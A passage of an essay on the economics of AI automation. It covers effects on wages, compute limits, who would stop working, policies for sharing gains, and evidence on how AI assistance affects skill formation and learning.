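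An economy can also grow quickly when land receives 5% of income. In Trammell and Korinek's model with land, ignoring population growth, technology improving by 1% a year supports growth of 1.5% a year when capital receives a third of income. If automation raises capital's share to 95%, leaving 5% for land, the same rate of improvement supports growth of 20% a year.

Wages could fall even without a shortage of land. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which some capital is robots that work without people and the rest is equipment that people use. When robots improve, investors move money into them until both kinds of capital earn the same return, which leaves workers with less equipment. If equipment earns a third of the income from the work people do with it, doubling the efficiency of robots lowers wages by 29% when technology for human workers stays the same. To keep wages from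 falling, that technology would have to improve at least half as fast as the robots. This danger is more immediate than a shortage of land, because data centres already compete with other investments for money and electricity.

Wages do better if machines are not perfect substitutes for people. In the version with scarce land and technology that improves only machines, wages still rise if the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is below 20, which would require people to have only a small advantage in some kinds of work. Edhan and Hellman also find that adding artificial labour raises people's income if the artificial labour is a poor enough substitute for them, and lowers it otherwise. Near full automation, total labour income can fall because there are fewer jobs, even if pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises.

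Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties gain when each specialises in what they give up least to produce. Barnett points out that this implies people can always find something useful to do, but not that their wages will buy enough food.

Barnett and Restrepo disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Barnett thinks wages could rise for many years after AGI, because AI would speed up invention. His long-run pessimism rests on physical limits to technology: productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good argument about the distant future, but it gives no reason to expect wages to collapse within 20 years. His 20-year forecast depends on AI multiplying faster than factories, power stations and railways, and he admits that AI would help build those too.

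Trammell and Korinek don't predict whether wages will rise or fall. They describe simulations by Korinek and Suh in which wages rise and then fall, ending at a low level once machines can do everything. But the final level depends on an assumption that data from today's economy can't test.

### Where things stand in late 2026

AI does not yet meet Restrepo's definition of AGI, which requires it to be capable of all the work that people do, including physical work. It writes much of the code that programmers used to write and contributes to scientific discoveries, but Trammell and Korinek see slower progress in robotics than in cognitive work. They also find no sign in American data up to 2025 of faster growth or of a rapid rise in information technology's share of capital. These data don't rule out a sudden acceleration, because one that started with automated research would hardly show in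 them beforehand.

There is no equally clear measure of how much research AI does. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that capital's share of spending on AI research is rising at an accelerating rate, but that share includes the computers that human researchers use as well as any that replace them. They also estimate that if software were as efficient as the human brain, at about 10^15 operations a second, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million artificial researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. Compute is therefore no longer the obvious obstacle to automating research, although most chips are used for other things.

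For the economy as a whole, compute is still scarce. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers who average 2,100 hours a year, while a chip can run for all 8,760 hours. Human work therefore equals about 840 million brains running non-stop, while existing chips equal about 10 million. If AGI arrived at today's level of compute, people would still supply about 99% of the combined total, and halving their hours would cut output almost in half. Compute would have to grow about 8,000-fold before people supplied only 1%.

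Nvidia's installed computing power has been doubling every ten months. At that rate, an 8,000-fold increase would take about 11 years from early 2026. Restrepo also cites a higher estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^18 operations a second, which would add about eight years. More efficient software would shorten these times.

Compute is growing fast enough to make such dates conceivable. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It also finds that the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

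Energy and money could slow this down well before compute has grown 8,000-fold. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI computing already draws about as much power as New York state. Without more efficient chips, 8,000 times as much compute would need 8,000 times that power. Epoch AI also projected in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year.

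Edhan and Hellman call automation self-sustaining once the savings of people who own machines and artificial labour can pay for its further expansion. Until then, expansion also depends on workers' savings, which automation can reduce by lowering wages. If the largest AI investors are spending more than their businesses bring in, automation is probably not yet self-sustaining.

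## When people can afford to stop working

An economy in which AI does most of the work can keep growing while people take time off, but someone who lives on wages still can't afford to. How much time off people can afford depends on their hourly wage and on any income they receive whether or not they work, such as dividends, rent, pensions and benefits. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, show how the wage and this other income determine who works. They take the wage as given, whatever automation has done to it.

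### The reservation wage

In their model, a woman works a share ℓ of her available time. Her labour productivity w is what she would earn in a year if she worked all of it. She also receives T a year from other sources, and she needs at least c₀ to survive. She consumes w·ℓ + T, and her utility is

u(w·ℓ + T − c₀) + v(1 − ℓ)

Here u is the satisfaction she gets from consumption above subsistence, and v is what she gets from leisure.

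If w + T is below c₀, she can't survive even by working all the time. If T alone is below c₀ but w + T is not, she has to work. Once T exceeds c₀ she has a choice. The first moments of work add satisfaction at a rate of w·u′(T − c₀) and take away leisure worth v′(1), so she works only if

w > v′(1)/u′(T − c₀)

The right side is her reservation wage, which rises with T because extra goods matter less to someone who already has plenty. Unlike in MaCurdy's function, even the first minute of work uses up valuable free time, so people can stop working completely.

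Suppose u and v are both logarithms with equal weight, subsistence costs $10,000 a year and T is $40,000. Then u′(T − c₀) is 1/30,000 and v′(1) is 1, which makes the reservation wage $30,000. Above it, the share of her time that she works is

ℓ = ½ − (T − c₀)/(2w)

If w is $60,000, she works a quarter of her available time, earns $15,000 and consumes $55,000. With 16 waking hours a day, that means 28 hours a week at about $10 an hour. Someone with the same productivity and no other income works more than twice as much:

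| Pay for a year of all available hours | Time worked with no other income | Time worked with $40,000 of other income |
|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | 54% | 38% |
| $60,000 | 58% | 25% |
| $30,000 | 67% | none |
| $20,000 | 75% | none |
| Below $10,000 | cannot survive | none |

When wages fall, people with enough other income work less and eventually stop, because the pay no longer makes up for the lost leisure, while people without it work longer to cover their basic needs. If machines push wages down, people who own capital could therefore end up with more free time and everyone else with less.

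Few people now have enough income from sources other than work to stop working. At a return of 5% a year, an income of $40,000 requires $800,000 of capital. Korinek and Juelfs report that the median American family's net worth equals only about two years of its income. At the same return, that would yield a tenth of the family's income. In 2019, 47% of American families owned no shares, even indirectly.

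Fixed hours raise the lowest wage people will accept. The woman with $40,000 of other income would work a few hours a week for just over $5 an hour. If every job takes 40 hours a week, she needs about $8 an hour, or $16,700 a year, because she gives up more valuable leisure with each extra hour. So some people who stop working altogether would have accepted a shorter week at lower hourly pay.

In this model, people who lose their work don't need their whole wage replaced to be as well off as before. Someone with a productivity of $60,000 and no other income earns $35,000 by working 58% of the time. A yearly payment of about $20,400 with no work would leave them equally satisfied, because they would also regain that time. This figure assumes that they lose only the wage.

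### Who would stop first

Korinek and Juelfs also work out who should work if a planner could assign everyone's job and income to maximize total utility. The planner gives everyone the same consumption, since an extra dollar is worth most to whoever has least. Faster workers are assigned longer hours, because they produce more per hour and an hour of leisure is worth the same to everyone.

Take an economy with equal numbers of two kinds of people, one with a productivity of $20,000 and the other $60,000. Both have the logarithmic utility of the earlier example, and machines add their output to whatever people produce:

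| | Time worked, $20,000 person | Time worked, $60,000 person | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| People live on their own wages, no machine output | 75% | 58% | $15,000 and $35,000 |
| Planner, no machine output | 25% | 75% | $25,000 each |
| Planner, machines make $10,000 per person | none | 67% | $30,000 each |
| Planner, machines make $25,000 per person | none | 50% | $40,000 each |
| Planner, machines make $70,000 per person | none | none | $70,000 each |

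The first two rows have the same total output, but the planner gets it with a quarter less work. When people live on their own wages, the less productive person works longest, because that is the only way to pay for necessities. As machines produce more, the planner phases out work, starting with the people who produce least. Korinek and Juelfs write that those people have a "comparative advantage in enjoying leisure". Many welfare systems do the reverse by requiring low-paid people to have a job to receive benefits.

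No government could carry out the plan exactly, because more productive people would get the same goods and less free time, and so would gain by pretending to be less able. Korinek and Juelfs accept this and treat the plan as a benchmark. The result also depends on counting everyone's welfare equally. In the United States, people near the top consume about four times as much as people near the bottom. Korinek and Juelfs calculate that this gap would be ideal only for a planner who gave the richer group's welfare 16 times as much weight as the poorer group's. That figure assumes a utility curvature of 2, and with logarithmic utility it would be 4 instead of 16.

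### What people get from work besides pay

Work can also give people company, a routine and a sense of purpose, or expose them to danger and boredom. Korinek and Juelfs add these benefits and drawbacks to the utility function, where they play the same role as job utility in Epstein and Kimball's account of past hours. A person who likes the work has a lower reservation wage. In the example, if satisfaction from the first hour of work offsets half the value of the leisure given up, the reservation wage falls from $30,000 to $15,000. If it offsets the full value, the person keeps working even at a wage of zero, however rich society becomes.

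The planner therefore phases out work first for people who produce little and don't enjoy it, and never for people who enjoy it enough. Korinek and Juelfs think most employees could be compensated for giving up their jobs with less than their present pay. They cite a Gallup finding that nearly 85% of employees worldwide, and 65% in the United States, are not engaged at work. This is weak support, because someone who is bored by a job may still depend on it for friends and a reason to get up in the morning.

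The harm that follows job loss suggests that many people depend on work. In research that Korinek and Juelfs cite, people who lose their jobs become less healthy and withdraw from social life, and their children do worse at school. Yet people who retire become happier on average. Korinek and Juelfs think this is partly because people describe retirement as a reward for decades of work, and partly because of the customs around it. They hope that a whole society could retire in the same spirit, although this might take a generation. But retired people, unlike most people who lose their jobs, have usually chosen when to stop and have a pension to live on. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much it would help to describe the end of work differently.

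People may also work too little for their own good or other people's. Someone who lets the days pass in loneliness might be happier in a job with regular company, but not realise it. Colleagues gain from each other's presence, and a country where most people have satisfactory jobs may be more stable. In the model, the best subsidy for an hour of work is

(benefit to others + benefit the worker overlooks)/u′(consumption − c₀)

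Dividing the benefits by the value of an extra dollar converts them into money. An extra dollar matters less to richer people, so the same benefits justify a larger subsidy as society gets richer. The subsidy can also be negative, because commuters slow each other down and people who work for status lower the status of everyone else.

Korinek and Juelfs nevertheless oppose making benefits conditional on work. People disagree about which of these side effects matter, and a work requirement would let some people impose their view on others. Clubs, schools or new customs might also provide company and structure better than unnecessary jobs. Korinek and Juelfs would support jobs during the transition for people who want them.

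### Jobs that stay human by preference

One objection is that people will always want some services from other people. Korinek and Juelfs call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They agree that enough of these jobs could keep wages above subsistence, but only if customers could tell a human from a machine, preferred the human even when the machine did the job better, and had enough income to pay.

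The first condition looks the easiest to meet. A robot priest might pass as human, but the law could require employers to disclose that it is a robot, just as food laws require labels. The second condition will probably hold for only some services. Few people would insist on a human driver if self-driving cars killed far fewer people, but they might still want to watch human athletes.

The third condition matters most for how people share the gains from automation. Nostalgic jobs pass money from one person to another, so they can support people only if someone already has money to spend. If most people receive dividends or benefits, they can employ each other, but if a few owners receive nearly all income, everyone else's pay depends on how much human service those owners want. A few essential jobs wouldn't support everyone either. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that needs human labour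 only to switch the machines on each morning. With everyone competing for that job, wages could fall below the cost of staying alive.

### When young workers cannot save

Most people build up non-wage income by saving part of their wages. If automation lowers wages before they have saved much, they may never own the machines that replace them.

*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) shows how this could make every later generation poorer. In its model, people live for two periods. The young are unskilled. They live on half their wages and invest the other half in machines and their own training. The old live on the income from both and leave nothing to their children. Machines are perfect substitutes for unskilled workers but make skilled workers more productive. There is no other technical progress.

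Machines then suddenly become ten times as productive:

| | Before | When machines improve | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the young | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 |
| Stock of machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Stock of skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.44 |
| Output | 18.1 | 51.9 | 22.7 |
| Lifetime welfare of people young at the time | 5.76 | 5.70 | 4.58 |

People who are already old when machines improve own both machines and skills, so their lifetime welfare is 11.22, almost twice what it would have been without the improvement. The young earn half as much as their parents did, so they save half as much. The next generation starts with fewer machines and skills, and its wages are lower still.

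In the long run, output is 25% higher than before the invention, but each generation's welfare is 20% lower. People earn a much higher return on their savings, so they consume more in old age than their grandparents did. However, they are so poor when young that they would have preferred to live before the invention. Output and welfare can therefore move in opposite directions even when people consume everything that isn't reinvested.

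The result requires machines to be good substitutes for unskilled workers. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's example, better machines lower the wage only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and unskilled workers is above 2.5, and they assume it is infinite. The result also requires the old to leave no inheritance.

*Robots Are Us*, a 2015 paper by Seth Benzell, Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Sachs, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion with a different kind of machine. In its model, young people either write software or provide services that only humans can perform. When technology lets software last longer, programmers at first earn more. As old programs accumulate, employers need fewer new ones and programmers' wages fall. Many programmers move into services, which lowers wages there too. The young then save less, and the economy ends up with less physical capital.

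In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas reports one of the paper's simulations, in which the share of software that lasts into the next period rises from zero to 70%. National income first rises by 7.8% but ends up 4.2% lower than at the start. Wages fall by 25%, the capital stock by 65% and long-run welfare by 16.5%. These results use a saving propensity of 0.2. At 0.85, welfare is permanently higher, because people save enough to maintain the capital stock despite lower wages.

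Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda also find, in *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, that better robots can reduce later output and welfare even without a separate service industry. In *Robots* (2015), they find that the danger is greatest when people save little and can easily replace human services with automated goods. In some versions, small improvements make later generations poorer while large ones make them richer, so early losses would not show that automation is bad in the long run.

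The danger in these models depends on whether parents spend everything. In many growth models, households care about their descendants and act as if they lived for ever. A shortage of capital then raises the return on saving, so they save more until the shortage disappears. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, defends the assumption that parents are selfish. He sees little evidence that people in rich countries care much about later generations, to whom they are leaving public debts and environmental damage. But he allows that some owners of software may have too much to spend in a lifetime. If they leave what they don't spend to their heirs, the economy has more capital than in his model, though very few people own it.

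Another reason for doubt, according to Imas, is that each period in *Robots Are Us* lasts 30 to 40 years, which would give governments and pension funds a long time to notice the shortage and save more. He thinks the model describes a real drag on growth but that output is unlikely to fall.

### When owners can finance automation themselves

Edhan and Hellman replace these generations with groups who save a fixed share of each kind of income. Automation becomes self-sustaining, or reaches "breakaway", once owners' savings alone can pay for it. This cannot happen in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, because people save only from wages and spend all their income from machines and skills.

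Suppose output is 100. Workers receive 60 and save 10% of it, while owners receive 40 and save 40% of it. Further automation requires an investment of 20, but owners save only 16, so they depend on workers' savings for the rest. This automation then reduces workers' share of output from 60% to 40%, and output itself to 90. Owners now receive 54 and save 21.6, so they can fund the next stage alone if it costs no more than that. Automation can therefore become self-sustaining while total output falls, because it moves income from workers to owners, who save a larger share of it.

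The same fall in wages thus has opposite effects on capital in the two models. The economy runs short of machines if owners spend what they receive, but if they save a large part of it, machines multiply and owners no longer need workers' savings. In either case, workers without capital get no share of the gain. Both models also assume a particular pattern of saving, and nobody has observed how owners behave when labour receives only a small share of income.

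A third possibility is that owners neither spend their income nor invest it. Imas describes an economy in which workers spend 90% of any extra income and owners spend 20%. Labour's share falls from 60% to 5%, prices fall by 30%, and people already have nearly as much of most things as they want. With investment left out, output drops by 48%, even though the machines could produce far more. Imas considers such a large fall unlikely, since owners would probably find new things to buy or invest in, and governments would respond before output fell that far.

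Korinek and Juelfs point out that production doesn't need human customers. Firms could use the entire output of existing machines to build more machines, and data centres could replace farmland. Measured output would grow quickly even if most people consumed no more than before, so growth figures would be a poor guide to how people were living.

### A three-day week or 40% unemployment

Tabarrok's comparison between a three-day week and 40% unemployment shows how much depends on who gets the free time. Suppose 100 people each earn $35,000 a year for a 40-hour week. AI then raises output per hour by two thirds, so 60% of the hours produce as much as before, and hourly pay rises in proportion. Under a three-day week, everyone earns $35,000 for working 24 hours a week. If employers instead dismiss 40 people, the other 60 earn about $58,300 each, still working 40 hours, and the 40 earn nothing.

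The second group can't survive without help. If the 60 pay enough tax to give each person in that group $15,000, they keep $48,300 each. With the logarithmic utility used above and subsistence at $10,000, average welfare is then the same as if everyone worked the three-day week and had $26,600 instead of $35,000. If taxes equalise income completely, the loss shrinks to about $600 a person. Almost all of the loss in this example therefore comes from unequal income. The rest arises because some people get tired from working more, while the others already have so much free time that they enjoy the extra hours less.

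The utility function in this example leaves out the harm that job loss can do to health and family life, so it understates how bad unemployment is. But it also treats everyone as equally productive, and sharing work equally lowers output if some people are much better at it. In the planner's economy with two kinds of people, giving both the same hours would lower consumption from $25,000 to $20,000 for the same total amount of work. This loss becomes small compared with total output once machines produce nearly everything.

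Tabarrok thinks the reduction in work could come as more holidays, a longer childhood or a longer retirement. In *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), he estimates that people spent about 30% of their lives working in 1870 and about 10% now. Yearly hours per worker fell by only about 40%, from nearly 3,000 to 1,800, so longer lives, schooling and retirement must have caused much of the change. He would welcome a further fall to 5% over the next 50 years, and suggests that governments declare an "AI dividend" of extra public holidays.

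Employers may not offer a four-day week voluntarily. Lichtenberg quotes Michael Manos, the chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, who said AI had cut an eight-hour job to two hours, and that he could now get 20 hours' worth of work. The firms in the four-day-week trials had volunteered. A law requiring a shorter week would cover other firms too, but it would help workers only if their hourly pay rose enough to make up for the lost hours.

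### Ways to share the gain

Shorter hours share out work and wages, so they become less useful as wages become a smaller part of income. Suppose output per person rises from $50,000 to $200,000 while labour's share falls from 60% to 5%:

| Per person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Pay | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Income from capital | $20,000 | $190,000 |
| Dividend from a public fund that owns a quarter of capital and pays out half its income | $2,500 | $23,750 |

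Before the change, sharing work more evenly could help someone without a job far more than the dividend could. Afterwards, even dividing pay equally gives each person only $10,000, less than half of what the dividend gives.

A government could tax profits to raise the same amount and pay it out as benefits. For now, Korinek and Juelfs prefer benefits that target people in need; in 2022, giving every American $1,000 a month would have used up almost all federal revenue. But they also want governments to stop making benefits conditional on work, and to set up a small universal basic income that grows with the non-labour part of national income. If output doubled while labour's share fell from 60% to 20%, that part would quadruple, and so would the payment. Taxes on wages couldn't pay for it, so governments would have to tax land, pollution or the windfalls of people who gain from automation.

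Benefits can also raise wages. People who receive them work less, so labor becomes scarcer and employers have to pay more or offer better conditions. Korinek and Juelfs prove this for an economy in which each extra hour of work adds less to output than the last. The effect would no longer occur in the long run of Restrepo's model, where the cost of compute determines the value of an hour of work, however few people work.

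Imas favours shared ownership over taxes on AI companies, because he thinks such taxes would discourage investment. A national fund could hold shares for everyone and pay dividends, as Alaska's does with oil money. He would not let people sell their stakes, since some would lose them to fraud or an emergency and then have neither wages nor capital. Korinek and Juelfs mention a proposal by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to make large companies give shares to such a fund. This requirement is effectively a tax, and investors who expect it may build less or move their money abroad. A fund that buys its shares avoids this problem, but the government needs money to buy them.

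When machines improve in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, public ownership of some of them can give later generations nearly three times the welfare they would have had without the improvement. The government takes 0.25 of the old generation's 1.13 units of machines. It uses part of the income from them to keep that stock constant and gives the rest to the young. The payment is more than twice their wage, and they save part of it, so the economy no longer runs short of machines and skills. The old still gain from better machines, though slightly less than they would without the levy. The levy does no damage partly because nobody expects it, and a government can rely on that surprise only once.

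These policies would mostly share income within a country, but wages could fall in countries that own few of the machines. Korinek and Juelfs calculate that paying everyone in the world $100 a year would have cost $790 billion in 2022, about as much as the ten most profitable companies earned in 2021. No international body can raise that much, so people in poorer countries would depend on aid or on what the owners of the machines chose to give.

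## What automation does to the building of human skill

Automation could make a society richer while leaving its people less skilled. Dividends and benefits can replace the income people lose when wages fall, but they don't give anyone a reason to train. People spend years learning a trade partly because skilled work pays more. They also learn much of it on the job, as Lucas stressed, and later teach it to beginners. Automation can shorten the time for which a skill earns extra pay, take over the simple work on which beginners practise, and leave experts with fewer beginners to teach.

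### What a year of training is worth

Suppose a woman who earns $40,000 a year can take a year off for a free course that would raise her pay by 10%, or $4,000 a year. With interest at 5%, a pay rise that lasts n years is worth

$4,000 × (1 − 1.05^(−n))/0.05

| How long the extra pay lasts | Present value of the extra pay | Gain after subtracting a year's lost pay |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | $68,600 | $28,600 |
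| 15 years | $41,500 | $1,500 |
| 5 years | $17,300 | −$22,700 |

The course pays off only if the skill keeps its value for about 15 years. If she expects the skill to last five years, she would need an extra $9,200 a year, or 23% of her present pay, to break even. A 15% chance each year that a machine takes over the skill lowers the value of the course about as much as knowing the skill will become worthless after five years. A yearly chance of just over 4% is enough to make the course a loss.

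If automation cuts all wages by the same proportion, training remains as good a deal as before. If a worker's present pay halves, and so does the extra pay she would earn after a course, the course costs her half as much in lost wages and brings in half as much. People lose their reason to train when skilled work no longer pays more than unskilled work. In Restrepo's model, where pay depends on the compute needed to replace a worker, this happens once AI can do the skilled task with as little compute as the unskilled one.

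### Fewer places beside the best workers

Some skills are hard to learn from any course. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) studies know-how that nobody can fully write down, such as an investment banker's sense of when a standard financial model doesn't fit the deal. People learn it by working beside someone who has it. According to research Ide cites, young engineers at one large American firm who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code.

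In Ide's model people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each expert's project consists of N routine tasks, of which machines do I and novices do the rest. A novice ends up with exactly the mentor's skill. The least skilled experts can't make a profit and hire nobody, while each of the others trains more than one novice, so the best skills spread. The state variable, meaning what one generation hands on to the next, is the distribution of skill among experts. In the long run, output grows each period by a factor of

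(N − I)^θ

where θ is not the labour elasticity but a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when exceptionally skilled experts are more common.

Now let machines take over more of the novices' tasks. In Ide's numerical illustration, each expert needs 1.7 novices before the change and 1.2 afterwards, machines are twice as productive as novices, θ is 0.5 and a period is about ten years. Growth falls from 2.7% a year to 0.9%, but output first jumps:

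| Years after the change | Output, compared with no further automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | +68% |
| 10 | +41% |
| 20 | +19% |
| 30 | about the same |
| 40 | −16% |
| 100 | −70% |

Every novice in this example still has a job, but some who would have worked for the best experts now work for weaker ones, so they learn less and later have less to teach.

The best experts take on too few novices because novices can't pay in full for what they learn. Novices have no savings, and no bank will lend against know-how that it can neither check nor seize, so the most they can offer is to work for nothing. Top experts therefore receive only part of the value of their teaching. They ignore the rest, which is the externality in the model, when they choose between a novice and a machine. Automation lowers welfare, measured as the discounted income of all generations, if the discount rate gives enough weight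 to later generations. With the numbers above, and leaving aside the cost of the machines, that means a rate below about 5% a year.

The result can reverse if machines save the experts time. Suppose an expert who used to run one project with 1.7 novices can now run two with 1.2 each. She then trains 2.4 people instead of 1.7, and growth speeds up. New tasks that need people have the same effect, and automating work that teaches novices nothing does no harm.

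Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like displacement. He cites one study in which firms that adopted it cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, and another in which early-career employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% in relative terms. Senior employment held up in both. But other studies find gains for younger workers or little effect, and none of the studies tracks where the displaced juniors went, which is what the model is about. The model also leaves out AI that can itself teach know-how or exercise judgement. If AI could do the expert's part of the work, a shortage of good mentors would no longer limit output.

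### Knowledge that nobody is paid to produce

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model knowledge that anyone can use, such as a solution posted online, as opposed to an expert's know-how, which reaches only a few people. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without the general knowledge.

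What people learn while solving their own problems can also help others. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug repairs her own system and, if she writes up the answer, helps everyone who meets the same bug later. She does the work for the repair and ignores the benefit to others, which is an externality.

The state variable is X, the stock of general knowledge. It measures how precisely people know a truth that keeps changing:

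next period's X = 1/(Σ² + 1/(X + new knowledge))

In the model, old knowledge goes out of date at a rate measured by Σ², and new knowledge is proportional to everyone's total effort to learn. AI gives each person advice on their own case but adds nothing to general knowledge. The more accurate the advice, the less people gain by working things out themselves, so they make less effort and produce less new knowledge.

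If Σ² is 0.1 and the stock of general knowledge, X, is 4, keeping X constant takes 2.67 units of new knowledge each period. If AI halves people's effort and nothing else changes, X falls to about 3 and stays there, because a smaller stock takes less new knowledge to maintain. But people with less general knowledge also gain less from studying their own case, so they cut their effort again and X falls further.

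The long-run outcome depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. If a 1% smaller reward lowers effort by less than 4%, general knowledge settles at a lower level. If it lowers effort by more than 4%, general knowledge falls to zero once AI is accurate enough, however much people started with. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse. In both cases, under a mild further assumption, long-run welfare falls once AI's advice passes a certain accuracy. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could deliberately make the advice less precise. In the model, better ways of sharing what people learn always raise welfare.

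The figure of 4 is high. The equivalent labour elasticity in MaCurdy's function is commonly set at 0.5, so learning would have to be eight times as responsive to its reward as working hours are. Learning may be more responsive, since skipping study is easier than skipping work, but the paper is theoretical and contains no estimate. The milder result, in which more accurate advice leaves people with less general knowledge, doesn't need such a high value.

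The assumption that AI adds no general knowledge is already wrong in some fields. AI makes its own discoveries where a computer can check the answer, as in formal proofs or the search for faster algorithms. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a steady supply of these discoveries keeps X above zero, although more accurate advice still lowers it. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations are identical and don't overlap, which leaves no older people to pass on what they know.

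*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which AI systems trained on local or specialised data reliably improve what people learn, while a single global system that updates too quickly does not.

### Learning with a machine that knows the answer

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether people learn less when AI gives them the answer. They recruited Americans online to solve fraction problems. Some could use GPT-5, which had been given the solutions, until the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first trial, with 305 people, those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

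This comparison was unfair because Liu and colleagues had dropped people who solved too few of the early problems, and AI could help weak participants stay in. A second trial, with 585 people, tested everyone beforehand. The gap shrank, with people who had used AI solving 71% of the problems and those without it solving 77%. The difference in skipping was too small to distinguish from chance. People who said they had mainly asked AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use AI, so differences in character may explain part of this gap, although the groups had scored about equally well beforehand. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern for logic puzzles. People asked for more help when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone.

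Those sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour. Knowledge at Wharton describes a longer experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. One group practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, another with a version that gave hints, and a third with textbooks alone. According to KQED, students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the textbook group but scored 17% worse on the test. Those given hints solved 127% more practice problems and largely avoided the loss on the test. Wrong answers may have caused some of the harm, since PsyPost reports that the ordinary chatbot was right only 51% of the time. Current models would make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but students would have just as little need to think.

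In several trials, AI that teachers or researchers had set up for teaching improved learning:

- *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students over three semesters. Lecturers designed the AI tools for their own courses, and students did better in supervised exams without AI.
- *One Click Away* (2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools of Khanmigo, an AI tutor set to coach rather than give answers. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, which is a small gain. It resembled the gains from Khan Academy's practice exercises, which the students were also using, so the tutor itself may have added little.
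- The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, ran a trial with 165 British pupils in which human tutors checked every message that an AI tutor wrote. They let 76% through with almost no changes, and the pupils who had the AI tutor learned at least as much as those who chatted with a human one.

It is less clear whether such gains last. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested more than 6,000 middle-school students a week after they had practised maths (*Making AI Tutoring Productive*). Gains were only marginally significant and were concentrated on material the students had practised with AI in a programme that made them master each step before moving on. *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of a Teacher-Supervised AI-Assisted Closed-Loop Learning Model* reports a trial with 386 animal physiology students. The AI-assisted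 group scored 94 in the final exam, against 89 for the others. In the next course it scored 86 against 84, a difference that could be due to chance.

Good tutoring could also speed up learning. *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* cites a randomised trial in which physics undergraduates learned more in less time with an AI tutor than in an active-learning class. In the Uzawa–Lucas model, this is a rise in B, the rate at which study builds skill. If B rises by 10%, people can study 9% less and their skill will grow as fast as before.

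### Programmers and doctors

Workers have deadlines, and their AI tools are not set to withhold answers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant. The AI group scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. It was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

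How the developers used AI seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. Those who handed all the coding to AI finished in 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. Those who had AI write the code and then asked about it until they understood it took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Each group had only a few people, who chose their own methods, so the scores are only suggestive.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar trade-off among 55 students. Those with AI scored 89% on the coding tasks, while those without it scored 69%. But straight after the session, only 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of the code they had handed in, compared with 85% of the others.

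An employer who looks at finished code can't easily tell whether the programmer understands it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site from 2018 to 2025 and identified which had qualified for supervised contests that prohibit AI. The patterns suggest that people who use AI to practise better qualify for these contests, while those who use it to avoid practice do not. Tests without AI could therefore preserve the reward for learning. If employers saw only AI-assisted work, they would pay both groups the same, and the extra pay in the training example would disappear even while the skill was still useful.

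The best-known evidence from medicine concerns doctors who had already learned their job. Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals* describes a study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done before the centres introduced AI with 648 done without AI afterwards. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

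Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and he suspects the doctors had come to rely on AI. But the study was a comparison over a few months, not an experiment on the doctors, so other changes, such as a different mix of patients, could account for some of the fall.

None of this research follows people long enough to show how AI affects a career. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) pointed out in May that the largest records of AI use contain no measure of learning, while the experiments that measure learning had at most about a thousand participants. The trial at 19 universities is much bigger, but it measures exam results, not what people can do ten years later.

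### When lost skill lowers output

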